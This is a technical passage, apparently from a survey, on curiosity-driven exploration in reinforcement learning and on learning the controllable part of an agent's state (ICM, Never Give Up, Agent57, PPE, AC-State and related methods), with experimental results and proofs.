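The two TRPO rows come from other researchers' experiments with a different learning algorithm, so the gap between 46.1 and 100 per cent isn't due only to the difference in curiosity rewards. ICM was added to the weaker algorithm, though, since A3C alone never succeeded. Replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers failed in every form tested, so ICM's success wasn't just the result of adding noise to the reward.

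To test the filter, they replaced a fixed region covering 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise and repeated the experiment in the sparse setting. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score. The pixel-predicting agent, which had succeeded at the same task without the noise, did much worse.

This is good evidence that inverse-dynamics features can keep noise from drowning out the rest of the reward. It is weaker evidence that they keep an agent from seeking out noise, because the noise here filled the same part of the view everywhere. Even the pixel-predicting agent couldn't get more of it by going elsewhere. A tree in one of the nine rooms would have been closer to the original example.

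### Mario without points

The agents also trained with no task reward. In *Doom*, the ICM agent learned to follow corridors and often crossed the whole map, while a randomly acting agent tended to get stuck against walls. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it got through more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because an agent that keeps dying sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops being surprising.

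A pit 38 per cent of the way through the level blocked further progress. Jumping it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that falls in learns nothing about what lies beyond, so curiosity doesn't guide it across.

When they moved the trained agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, compared with 42 for an agent trained only on that level for more than three times as long. But when the transferred agent continued to train there on curiosity, its distance fell to 97. It had reached a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point had become predictable. With almost no reward left to learn from, its policy slowly got worse, which they compare to boredom.

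### A retest in changing mazes

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, rebuilt ICM to compare it with their own method. With PPO, a newer learning algorithm, ICM learned to reach the goal reliably in all three settings on the same *Doom* map, so the original result holds up.

They then used mazes whose layout and wall textures changed with every episode. The agent earned 10 points each time it found the goal and had two minutes to find it as often as it could. In some versions, a fresh pattern of white noise covered the lower right quarter of the view at every step, whatever the agent did. The scores are means over 30 runs:

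| Mazes | Noise | PPO alone | PPO with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | None | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Easier | Quarter of the view | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Harder | None | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Harder | Quarter of the view | 8.7 | 6.0 |

The bottom two rows matter most. In the harder mazes, noise made no difference to the agent without curiosity, but it turned ICM's advantage into a disadvantage. That should not have happened if the features had kept out the noise completely. Savinov and colleagues were promoting a rival method, though, and scores varied widely between runs. They had also tuned ICM on the easier mazes without noise and chosen a weight of 0.96, compared with β = 0.2 in the original, so the inverse model counted for much less. Even so, the experiment has ten times as many runs per method as the original white-noise test, and it suggests that the perfect score in that test was specific to its one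 fixed map.

The curious agent also explored poorly when it had no task. In a version with neither task reward nor weapons, it covered well under half as much ground as PPO, which had no reward to learn from. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues guessed that it lingered near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view the most. A filter based on control doesn't screen out these changes, because the agent's own turning causes them.

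### Random features do nearly as well

In the original comparison, ICM differed from the pixel-predicting agent in both what it predicted and how much. It predicted features learned by inferring the agent's actions, and these were only 288 numbers rather than a whole image. Either difference could explain why ICM did better.

The study by Burda, Pathak and colleagues helps to separate the two. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated physics tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. They compared four kinds of features for the forward model to predict, and judged them by three properties. Features should be compact, so that they are easy to predict; sufficient, meaning that they contain everything important; and stable, because a reward that keeps changing is hard to learn from.

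| Features | Source | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | A network with random weights that never trains | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder | A network that learns to compress and reconstruct images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics | A network that learns to guess the action | Yes | Maybe | No |

The "maybe" for whether inverse-dynamics features are sufficient reflects the problem of the vehicle.

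Predicting pixels worked badly in every environment tested. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable, so only random and inverse-dynamics features were tested on all 48 Atari games. Trained on curiosity alone, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75 per cent of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. In a direct comparison, inverse-dynamics features won in 55 per cent of the games, or about 26 of 48, a margin that would often arise by chance if the two were equally good.

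A network with random weights is not trained to pick out what the agent controls. If it does almost as well, most of the benefit in these games must come from predicting something smaller and more stable than pixels, not from filtering out what the agent can't control. The Mario results suggest the same. The study's most successful agent used random features and discovered 11 levels, whereas the original ICM agent had crossed about a third of one, though the newer agent also had far more training and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

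The games may have contained little for the filter to remove. Burda and colleagues saw no agent drawn to randomness in them, and suggest that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve the important information. Random features might well have failed with noise covering 40 per cent of the screen, but neither study tested that.

Inverse-dynamics features had a clearer advantage when the agent moved to a new level. After training on Mario's first level, agents with either kind of features did well on a second level with similar colours. On another level, with a night-time colour scheme, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited from its earlier training. This makes sense if the features describe what the agent does more than how the scene looks, but two pairs of levels are weak evidence, and Burda and colleagues call for more analysis.

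### Inverse models since 2025

ICM is now often used as a standard comparison. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of exploration in simulated zebrafish, runs it with the original β of 0.2, and a study of fruit flies, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), lists it among the proposed forms of curiosity. Newer curiosity rewards don't necessarily have an inverse model. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) reward simulated robot arms for images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly and for movements whose results are hard to predict in the autoencoder's features. Adding the second reward reduced the autoencoder's error on new images by 14.5 per cent. They compare each prediction error with the usual error in that situation, rather than filtering the features, so errors that are always high earn little. Their main scene contained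 only the robot, so it did little to test this protection.

Inverse models are also used in world models, which predict the results of actions so that an agent can plan. Many recent world models predict features instead of pixels and are trained without a reward. As with ICM's forward loss, this allows collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same features, so the forward model is always right but the features are useless. An inverse loss prevents complete collapse because an action can't be inferred from two identical sets of features. According to *Σ-LeWM* (2026), world models increasingly use inverse dynamics to make their features relevant to control.

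Ivashkov and colleagues use the inverse loss as their only protection against collapse. In their simplest test, each action moves one or more coloured dots on a white image. The encoder could use 64 dimensions, but with one controllable dot it used essentially two, matching the dot's coordinates. When they added a second dot that moved at random, it still used two. In another test, when the agent controlled a triangle's movement but not its rotation, an image reconstructed from the features showed a round blur in the right place. These are the clearest demonstrations so far that the two losses together can produce features that leave out what the agent can't control, as Pathak and colleagues wanted with the leaves. On a task with a robot gripper and a cube, planning with the features succeeded in 84 per cent of trials, against 59 per cent for a method that prevents collapse by forcing the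 features into a bell-curve distribution.

However, the inverse model can sometimes predict the action without using what changed. If an agent always turns left at a red wall, the model can predict the turn from the wall alone, so training can lead the encoder to represent the wall's colour even if turning has no effect on it. Ivashkov and colleagues list such habits among the limitations of their method. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) addresses the problem by giving the inverse model only the difference between the two sets of features, so that it has to predict the action from what changed. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) instead train the model to distinguish the right action from those that belong to other transitions. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) has the model reconstruct a whole sequence of actions from its first and last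 states, because ordinary training can lose the features an agent needs to keep an unstable system steady.

In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) tested how much distraction an inverse loss can withstand. They trained Ivashkov and colleagues' model on images with coloured rectangles sliding along the edges, where they didn't cover the task. They compared it with their own model, which splits the features into two parts. The model learns to make the action inferable from the first part, and it uses the action to predict that part's future. It predicts the second part's future without the action, and training penalises the model if the action can be inferred from that part. Only the first part is used for planning.

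| Task | Rectangles | Success, one set of features | Success, split features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a thin two-jointed arm | 2 | 10% | 48% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 2 | 86% | 87% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 64 | 27% | 57% |
| Walking between two rooms | 2 | 98% | 95% |
| Walking between two rooms | 32 | 46% | 82% |

In the failure with the arm, the features collapsed rather than letting distractors into an otherwise good description. A network trained to reconstruct the scene from those features left the arm out entirely. Byrd and colleagues suspect that such a thin arm gives the model too little signal to learn from. So an inverse loss, which should at least preserve what the agent controls, can fail to do so when the controllable part of the image is small.

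Splitting the features helps, but it works on the assumption that the uncontrollable part of the world never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues point out that a person working next to the robot would violate this assumption. Such a person is like the vehicle that Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to keep, because both can affect the agent but are outside its control.

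## Counting new states by controllable features in Never Give Up

Noise can spoil rewards for novelty, which favour rarely visited states, just as it can spoil rewards for prediction error. If a random pattern covers part of the screen, no two images are the same, so an agent that counts visits to whole images finds something new at every step, even while standing still. Never Give Up uses a remedy similar to ICM's. The agent counts visits using only the part of the image that its actions change.

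### Finding the avatar

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, called this part the "contingent region" and defined it precisely. A pixel belongs to the region if at least two of the available actions would give it different colours in the next image. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the region surrounds the chicken and leaves out the cars. Bellemare and colleagues could compute the region exactly because an emulator can return to an earlier moment and run a different action. They used such examples to train a classifier that recognises the region from the colours around each pixel. They then tracked the player's character and used its position to improve the agent's estimates of future reward, but not to guide exploration.

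Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, did, and their method finds the avatar without rewinding the game. Their network divides the screen into a grid of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell produces its own guess at the agent's last action, and the network combines the guesses using weights that add up to 1. Training it to identify the right action shifts the weight to the cells that reveal the action, which usually contain the avatar. The cell with the largest weight serves as the avatar's position (x, y), and was typically one or two cells from the true one. The exploration reward is

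r_int = 1/√N(x, y, c, R)

where N is the number of times the agent has encountered this combination during training, c is the room and R is the score so far in the episode. The reward is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. The room doesn't come from the action-guessing network. A separate procedure passes each image through an untrained random network and groups similar results together. The score helps because it can indicate, for example, whether the agent has already picked up a key.

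The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of trap-filled rooms, keys and locked doors in which random play scores nothing. After 100 million steps, the standard algorithm A2C reached a best average of 13 points without the counting reward and 6,635 with it. Counting with the true position and room, read from the game's memory, gave almost the same result, 6,600. PPO with the counting reward scored 11,618 points after 500 million steps, a record at the time for agents without human demonstrations or privileged information.

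Choi and colleagues also removed parts of the description to see which ones mattered:

| What the A2C agent counted | Score in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|
| Room | 15 |
| Room and score so far | 9 |
| Position and room | 6,558 |
| Position, room and score so far | 6,635 |

The avatar's position clearly helped, and replacing it with random coordinates worked no better than leaving it out. But every agent that counted position also counted the room, so the results show that the controllable part was necessary but don't show that it was enough on its own.

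### An embedding, a memory and a slow multiplier

A grid position can summarize the state of a game with one avatar, but many environments have no such simple summary. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) replaces the position with learned features, and exact counts with a measure of similarity. The agent computes its reward as follows.

1. An encoder f turns the image into a short list of numbers, or embedding. It trains as part of an inverse model, like ICM's encoder, but there is no forward model.
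2. The agent keeps a memory of the embeddings from the current episode. The memory starts empty and gains one entry per step.
3. The agent finds the ten stored embeddings closest to the current one. For each, it divides the squared distance d² by d_m², a running average of such distances, and calculates a similarity:

   K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε), with ε = 0.001

   An identical embedding has a similarity of 1, and one at the typical distance has about 0.001.
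4. The sum of the ten similarities stands in for the number of visits, which gives the episodic reward:

   r_episodic = 1 / (√ΣK + 0.001)

5. A lifelong novelty factor α, which changes slowly over many episodes, scales the result:

   r_int = r_episodic · min{max{α, 1}, 5}

The factor α comes from random network distillation, or RND. One network has random weights that never change, and a second learns to reproduce its output. The second network makes large errors on unfamiliar images and smaller ones as they become familiar. The agent sets α to 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its average. The formula keeps the multiplier between 1 and 5, so lifelong novelty can increase the reward up to fivefold but never reduce it.

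Suppose the agent enters a place it has not yet visited in this episode, and its ten nearest neighbours in memory are all at the typical distance. The agent then keeps returning, and the place produces exactly the same embedding each time:

| Visit | ΣK | Episodic reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Second | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Tenth | 9.00 | 0.33 |

After that, the reward levels off at about 0.32, because only ten neighbours count. If α is 3 while the place is unfamiliar, the agent receives 29.7 instead of 9.9 for its first visit. Many episodes later, α no longer increases the reward, but the agent still receives 9.9 for its first visit in each episode. This persistence gives the method its name. An agent whose novelty reward fades permanently has no reason to return to a familiar corridor, even if the corridor leads somewhere new.

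A reward that never fades could also permanently distract the agent from its task. The agent therefore learns 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight β on the intrinsic reward, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained only on the game's score, and the main results come from that policy.

### A maze with flashing walls

The example assumes that the same place always produces the same embedding. If noise moved the embedding by the typical distance each time, the tenth visit would earn 9.9, the same as the first. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a 21-by-21-cell maze, where each piece of wall took one of five colours at random at every step. Each episode used a new maze and ended if the agent walked into a wall, and there was no task reward.

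With the learned embedding, the agent followed each branch as far as it could, then turned back, often retracing a few dozen steps to reach an unexplored area. With an untrained random encoder, the agent learned to avoid the walls but did not explore. It could earn reward by moving back and forth between two cells, because the changing colours made each embedding seem new. An agent rewarded by RND alone did no better than the one with the random encoder.

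The comparison with the random encoder is the paper's clearest evidence for the controllable embedding, because only the encoder changes. Random features had done almost as well in Burda and colleagues' games, which seemed to contain little distracting noise, but the maze results show that the choice of features can matter a lot when there is plenty of noise.

The walls are noise that the agent does not control. The detached combination lock is a bigger problem for Never Give Up than for ICM, whose reward fades once the agent can predict the dials. Never Give Up treats each new combination as a new controllable state, and the agent can collect the rewards again in every episode. If the embedding records the face of a die, the reward for rolling it soon falls because all six faces are in memory, but a device that showed a new picture at every press could keep producing reward.

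### The hard Atari games

Never Give Up builds on R2D2, a reinforcement-learning system that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Never Give Up for 35 billion frames per game. The table gives rounded scores for six games in which rewards are hard to find. It includes scores for the system's successor, Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues introduced later that year in *Agent57* (2020).

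| Game | Average human | R2D2 with RND | Never Give Up | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,400 | 15,600 | 14,100 | 19,200 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,800 | 10,400 | 10,400 | 9,400 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,500 | 0 | 8,400 | 18,800 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,600 | 19,500 | 100,000 | 79,700 |
| *Solaris* | 12,300 | 4,300 | 4,900 | 44,200 |
| *Venture* | 1,200 | 2,700 | 1,700 | 2,600 |

Never Give Up was the first agent to achieve a positive score in *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-crafted features. Episodic novelty was mainly responsible, since the agent still scored 7,700 without the RND factor, while R2D2 with RND scored nothing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, removing the RND factor reduced the score from 10,400 to 3,000, not far above the 2,300 that R2D2 achieved with no intrinsic reward. Most of the gain in this game therefore depended on RND, which works on the whole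 image and isn't affected by the controllability filter.

The Atari experiments varied the size of the embedding, the number of neighbours and the number of policies, but did not replace the learned encoder with a random one. So they don't show how much of the benefit comes from controllable features rather than from simply having an episodic memory.

Agent57 kept the same novelty reward but changed how the agent learned from it. One reason for the change showed up in a small test, where an agent in an empty room could earn a point by stepping on a coin, which also ended the episode. The agent could collect the most novelty reward by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square, so exploring and scoring required opposite behaviour. As the intrinsic reward grew, it became harder to train a single network to do both. Agent57 uses separate networks to estimate future task reward and future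 intrinsic reward. It also has a controller that chooses among the 32 policies according to their recent scores, and it trains on longer sequences of play.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the average human score in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, though it needed 78 billion frames to do so in the last game, *Skiing*. R2D2 with a similar controller but no novelty reward beat the human score in 54 games, all except *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*. The novelty reward therefore seems to have been essential for beating the human score only in these three.

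### What leaked through the filter

To find out what the embedding contained, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the avatar's position and the room number from it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, without altering the encoder. The predicted position was accurate to within 10 per cent of its range, as one would expect of features that reveal the agent's movements. The model also identified the room correctly almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent by chance.

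The encoder's training didn't require it to represent the room. The inverse model predicts the action taken between two successive images, which nearly always show the same room, so the room number is little help. But as with ICM, the inverse loss didn't penalise the encoder for keeping such information. Some of it may have helped, because the effect of pushing the joystick up depends on whether there is a ladder.

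A fixed background also interferes less with the inverse model than flashing walls do. The model can mistake random changes between two images for effects of the action, so training favours an encoder that filters them out. A background that stays the same is easy to ignore, so there is less pressure on the encoder to remove it. This would explain how the same kind of encoder could filter out the wall colours in the maze but keep information about the room in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

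The leak of room information into the embedding probably helped. If the embedding had contained only the avatar's position on the screen, the same position in two rooms would have counted as one place, and the agent would have earned little for entering a new room. Choi and colleagues had to add the room separately, while Never Give Up got some of that information by accident through the embedding and more through RND. Nobody removed the room from the embedding to measure the effect, so how much it contributed to the agent's success is unknown.

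A further test supports the view that a stricter filter would have been worse. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues replaced the embedding with the avatar's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held, all read from the game's memory. A single-policy agent then scored close to 15,000 points, compared with 8,700 for its counterpart with learned features. The agent with hand-picked features cleared its memory only every three episodes, which may explain part of the gain. By the end of training, it averaged 14,660 points in the first of the three episodes and 34,040 in the third, because it tried a different combination of keys and doors in each episode. The agent with learned features did not vary the combinations, presumably because the embedding represented the number of keys too faintly.

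The agent controls the room and the keys, but over many steps rather than one. An inverse model that looks at two successive images captures only immediate control. A better measure of control would therefore have kept, by design, some of the information that leaked through the filter. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest looking for features that go beyond a simple inverse model.

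### Results on smaller budgets

In their 2025 study of learning progress, Hou and colleagues reimplemented Never Give Up, which had no official code, and ran it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. They stopped after 50 million steps because its full training takes days, and by then it had earned no task reward. Their own method earned reward within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

At the usual four frames per step, 50 million steps are 200 million frames, less than 1 per cent of the 35 billion in the original experiments, so the result doesn't contradict the original score. It suggests that the method learns slowly, although a reimplementation may also differ from the original in ways that affect the score.

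The slowness doesn't seem inherent in either counting controllable states or Never Give Up's reward. Choi and colleagues' A2C agent, which counted controllable states, reached 4,100 points within 50 million steps. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) kept Never Give Up's reward but rebuilt much of Agent57's learning process. For example, its agent, MEME, trains all its policies on each piece of experience, instead of only the policy that collected it. MEME beat the average human score in all 57 games within 390 million frames, about twice the budget of the 2025 test.

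Newer episodic rewards often measure novelty in other ways. Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance, a 2025 method, compares states by how long it takes to get from one to another. In a three-dimensional maze without added noise, Hou and colleagues found that it covered more of the maze than any other method they tried, narrowly beating their own method. But in a test with handwritten digits, it kept giving a higher reward to a transition that led to a random digit than to one that always led to the same image. They argue that such methods can't recognise noise until their memory is varied, so an agent may waste much of its early exploration on noise.

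## Recovering the controllable part of the state with a guarantee

Never Give Up's encoder kept the room number in *Montezuma's Revenge* largely by luck. Another encoder could have dropped it and still predicted the agent's actions almost as well. Since 2021, researchers have developed training methods with proofs that, given enough data, the learned features keep everything the agent controls and drop the rest. The proofs hold only in environments that meet strict conditions.

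### Ducks on a pond

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, imagine an agent walking along a path beside a pond. Its actions change its position, but its camera also records ducks, ripples and changing light, which its actions don't affect. Unlike a screen of random dots, this noise has a pattern over time. A duck's position now is a good guide to its position a second later, so a model that learns to predict the whole view will use much of its capacity to predict ducks.

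Their formal version of this situation is the exogenous block Markov decision process. The state of the world has two parts: a controllable state s, here the agent's position, and an exogenous state e, here the ducks and everything else. The two parts evolve separately:

p(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(e′ | e)

The action a appears only in the first factor, and e has no effect on s. Together, s and e generate the observation x, which is all the agent sees. "Block" refers to the assumption that no observation can come from two different states, so the agent can in principle work out s from x. It has to learn how to do this without knowing which parts of the image matter. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a related model in which the state comes already divided into its two components.

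Finding s can greatly reduce the amount of data an agent needs. If the path has 20 positions and each of ten ducks can be in any of 50 places, the ducks can be arranged in nearly 10¹⁷ ways. An agent that treats every arrangement as a new state may never see the same state twice, while an agent that has found s has only 20 states to explore. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, compare this to the video game *Link's Awakening*, which took up 8 megabytes in 1993 and 5.8 gigabytes in a 2019 remake with similar gameplay but new graphics.

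An encoder can fail by splitting one controllable state into many, one for each arrangement of the ducks. It can also fail by merging states that the agent can choose between, and inverse models are prone to this.

### Position modulo 3

Suppose an agent in a long corridor can step left, stay or step right. The cells are numbered, starting well away from the ends, and the encoder keeps only the remainder when a cell's number is divided by 3. Stepping right moves the remainder forwards through the cycle 0, 1, 2, stepping left moves it backwards, and staying leaves it unchanged. The remainders before and after a step therefore determine the action, so the inverse loss is zero even though cells 0, 3 and 6 have the same features.

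Adding a forward loss, as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module does, would not help, because the current remainder and the action perfectly predict the next remainder. If Never Give Up used these features, its agent would find nothing new after the first three cells.

The inverse model has to tell two states apart only if the agent could have reached either of them in one step from the same place. No cell is one step away from both cell 0 and cell 3, so the model doesn't have to distinguish them. Efroni and colleagues prove that an encoder can always merge two states with no common predecessor without increasing the inverse loss. They also construct a small deterministic world in which this merging makes exploration fail. An agent trying to reach the merged state can succeed every time by going to one of the two original states and never visiting the other.

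The loss permits such mergers but does not require them. When Ivashkov and colleagues trained a one-step inverse model on images of a movable dot, it mapped a grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid in feature space without merging distant positions. They suggest that training favours this arrangement because each action then shifts the features by a fixed amount, which is a simple way to make the action recoverable. They acknowledge that existing guarantees don't cover their method, which uses single steps and continuous positions.

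### Inferring the whole path

Efroni and colleagues avoid the problem by having the agent infer its whole sequence of actions, not just the last one. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), works in episodes that all start from nearly the same controllable state. For each time step h, it proceeds as follows.

1. Take a list with one action sequence for each controllable state that the agent can reach in h − 1 steps.
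2. Extend every sequence by every possible action.
3. Run many episodes. In each, follow one of the extended sequences, chosen at random, and record the final observation.
4. Train a classifier to infer from the final observation which sequence the agent followed.
5. If the classifier gives two sequences almost the same probability whatever the observation, conclude that they lead to the same state and delete one.

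In the corridor, two steps allow nine sequences but only five final cells. Left-right, right-left and stay-stay all end where they began, so PPE keeps one of the three. The ducks don't affect the result because the agent chooses its sequence without looking at them, so any given arrangement of ducks is as likely after one sequence as after another. Different cells can't merge, because a sequence that ends in one never ends in another.

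With probability at least 1 − δ, PPE finds a way to reach every controllable state, using a number of episodes that grows no faster than

S²A²H · ln(|F|SAH/δ)

where S is the number of controllable states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and |F| the number of classifiers that the learning algorithm can choose from. The number of exogenous states does not appear. The proof does assume that F contains the ideal classifier and that actions almost always have the same effect. With 100 controllable states and 20 steps, an action may go astray only about once in 16,000 attempts.

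The experiments with PPE used a task that resembles a combination lock, with ten possible actions per step. A wrong action leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode, and the reward comes only at the end. PPE solved the task at every length tested, from 5 to 40 steps. A standard algorithm with RND, the novelty bonus that Never Give Up also uses, solved it at 10 steps but not at 20. An agent with one-step inverse features failed even at 5 steps, and its features did not reliably separate two states that it needed to tell apart.

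In a second test, the agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid while coloured ellipses drifted across the image. PPE needed about 200,000 episodes per time step to stop merging different states, even though the agent had at most 196 combinations of position and direction.

### Inferring the first action

PPE is impractical for a robot that can't return to the same starting point after every attempt. Lamb and colleagues developed a method, AC-State, that learns from one continuous run. It takes two observations k steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. The loss is

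−log p(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)

where f is the encoder and training picks k at random between 1 and a maximum K.

In the corridor, two steps are enough to separate cells 0 and 3. An agent that starts in cell 1 and picks two actions at random can reach cell 0 by left-stay or stay-left, and cell 3 only by right-right. If the encoder merges these cells, all three first actions are equally likely, and the average loss is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If it separates them, the first action must have been right for cell 3 and is equally likely to have been left or stay for cell 0, so the average loss falls to 0.67 bits. Position modulo 5 would still minimise the loss for one and two steps, but each increase in K forces the encoder to separate cells that are two positions farther apart.

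The loss alone doesn't make the encoder discard the ducks, because an encoder that copied the whole image would also minimise it. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those with the lowest loss. The implementation approximates this by adding noise to the features and rounding them to a limited set of codes.

The proof has two halves. Knowing the exogenous state never improves the prediction, so an encoder that drops it can still reach the lowest loss. Merging any two controllable states makes some prediction worse, so the encoder must keep them all. Both halves assume unlimited data and rely on further conditions:

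- The number of controllable states is finite, which excludes continuous movement.
- The controllable state responds to actions without randomness.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps, which excludes irreversible damage.
- The agent tries every action in every controllable state, and its choices don't depend on the exogenous state. Otherwise the ducks would help predict its actions, and the encoder would keep them.

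Lamb and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that moved at random between nine positions for six hours. Its camera also recorded a television, flashing lights, toy birds and passing people. The researchers then measured how well the features identified the arm's position and how far the learned effects of actions differed from the true ones.

| Method | Position identified correctly | Error in effects of actions |
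|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model ignored the television but confused the three positions in the middle row, because merging them does not make one-step prediction any worse. The corridor problem can therefore arise in a real system, though this one is very simple, with only nine positions.

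AC-State can also guide exploration. In another experiment, the agent saw nine mazes but controlled a character in only one of them, and some of its actions sent the character back to the start. The agent counted its visits to each learned state, picked rarely visited states as goals and planned routes to them. Within 25,000 steps it reached all 68 positions, while agents with autoencoder or contrastive features reached 20. It used more than 68 learned states, so it needlessly represented some positions with more than one state.

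A third experiment, in a simulated house, is weaker evidence. The model was trained to predict which viewpoint the agent would move to, which is almost the same as training it to predict the agent's location.

### Two loops and a chessboard

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found and corrected a mistake in the proof for AC-State. To separate two states, AC-State needs a third state from which the agent can reach either of them in exactly the same number of steps. Levine and colleagues call the smallest such number the witness distance. The original proof wrongly assumed that the witness distance never exceeds D, the greatest distance between any two states.

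In one example, two one-way loops start at the same junction. The long loop passes through a red room and then a blue room before returning to the junction, while the short loop passes only through a green room. Any place is at most three steps from any other, so D is 3. But no place leads to both the blue room and the green room in the same number of steps if that number is three or fewer, so with K = 3 the encoder can merge the two rooms without increasing its loss. In exactly four steps from the junction, the agent can reach either room, by taking the short loop and then walking to the blue room or by taking the long loop and then entering the green one.

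Levine and colleagues prove that a finite witness distance is at most 2D² + D, and that in the worst case it grows with the square of D. If D is 10, the guarantee may require predictions spanning up to 210 steps.

The witness distance can also be infinite. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square of the other colour at every step. It can never reach a white square and a black one in the same number of steps from the same start. AC-State can therefore merge squares of different colours, however large K is.

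Their repair, ACDF, adds a forward loss that also trains the encoder. If two merged squares have different neighbours, the forward model can't predict where an action will lead, and the loss rises. The only states that stay merged are those whose differences follow a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, so those differences belong in the exogenous state anyway.

One of Lamb and colleagues' examples is a harmless merger of this kind. To show that one-step inverse models fail, they describe a ring of six states in which the agent can only move forwards or backwards, and an encoder that merges opposite states. In each opposite pair, one state is odd-numbered and the other even-numbered, and the agent alternates between odd and even states whichever action it takes. The merger therefore loses nothing the agent controls, and AC-State would allow it too. If the agent could also stay put, as in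 the corridor, it could choose between opposite states, and the merger would lose something it controls.

In mazes without such a cycle, both AC-State and ACDF learned usable features in all 20 training runs. In a maze with one, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues concede that AC-State's failures are "edge cases", because AC-State works with K = D if the agent can stay put in even one state. ACDF also sometimes needed less data in worlds where AC-State worked.

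The guarantees for AC-State and ACDF still assume unlimited data. In *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) gave the first guarantee for a finite amount of data from one continuous run. Their algorithm, STEEL, repeats a fixed sequence of actions. The controllable state responds deterministically, so it eventually settles into a cycle, and the agent keeps returning to the same states without a reset. The agent can wait long enough between samples that the exogenous state, which it can't influence, is almost independent from one sample to the next. The amount of data needed depends on how long this wait must be, but not on how many values the exogenous state can have. So far, Levine and colleagues have demonstrated STEEL only on two toy problems.

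### The traffic light

A filter that kept only what the agent controls would remove the colour of a traffic light, even if the agent needed it to act well. Rakelly and colleagues proved that inverse objectives can be insufficient for control. Their proof covers observations any number of steps apart, so predicting over longer intervals does not solve the problem. In their smallest counterexample, an agent with inverse features earns half the reward of an optimal one.

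They also tested for the problem in a game where the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions, froze them, and then trained agents on only the encoders' features. The agent with inverse features learned more slowly than the one with forward features and ended with a lower score. A second network, trained to locate the fruit from the inverse features, made large errors. Adding random coloured circles to the background widened the gap.

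Forward features keep whatever is predictable, so they would keep the ducks as well as the fruit and the traffic light. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that features with less information than these can't be sufficient for every possible task. If they are right, features that leave out the ducks will be insufficient for some task, such as photographing ducks.

The traffic light doesn't physically stop the car, so it can belong to the exogenous state, which by definition never affects s. The theorems then guarantee that the encoder will drop it. The vehicle in Pathak and colleagues' example, however, can hit the agent and change where it ends up, so it would have to be part of the controllable state, but another driver's behaviour is too unpredictable for the theorems to apply.

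Efroni and colleagues propose using PPE's filter only for exploration. PPE produces a list of action sequences that reach every controllable state. If a task later depends on the exogenous state, a second algorithm can use those sequences to gather experience and learn a policy from the full observations, which still include the light. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on the number of exogenous states.

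### Keeping both parts

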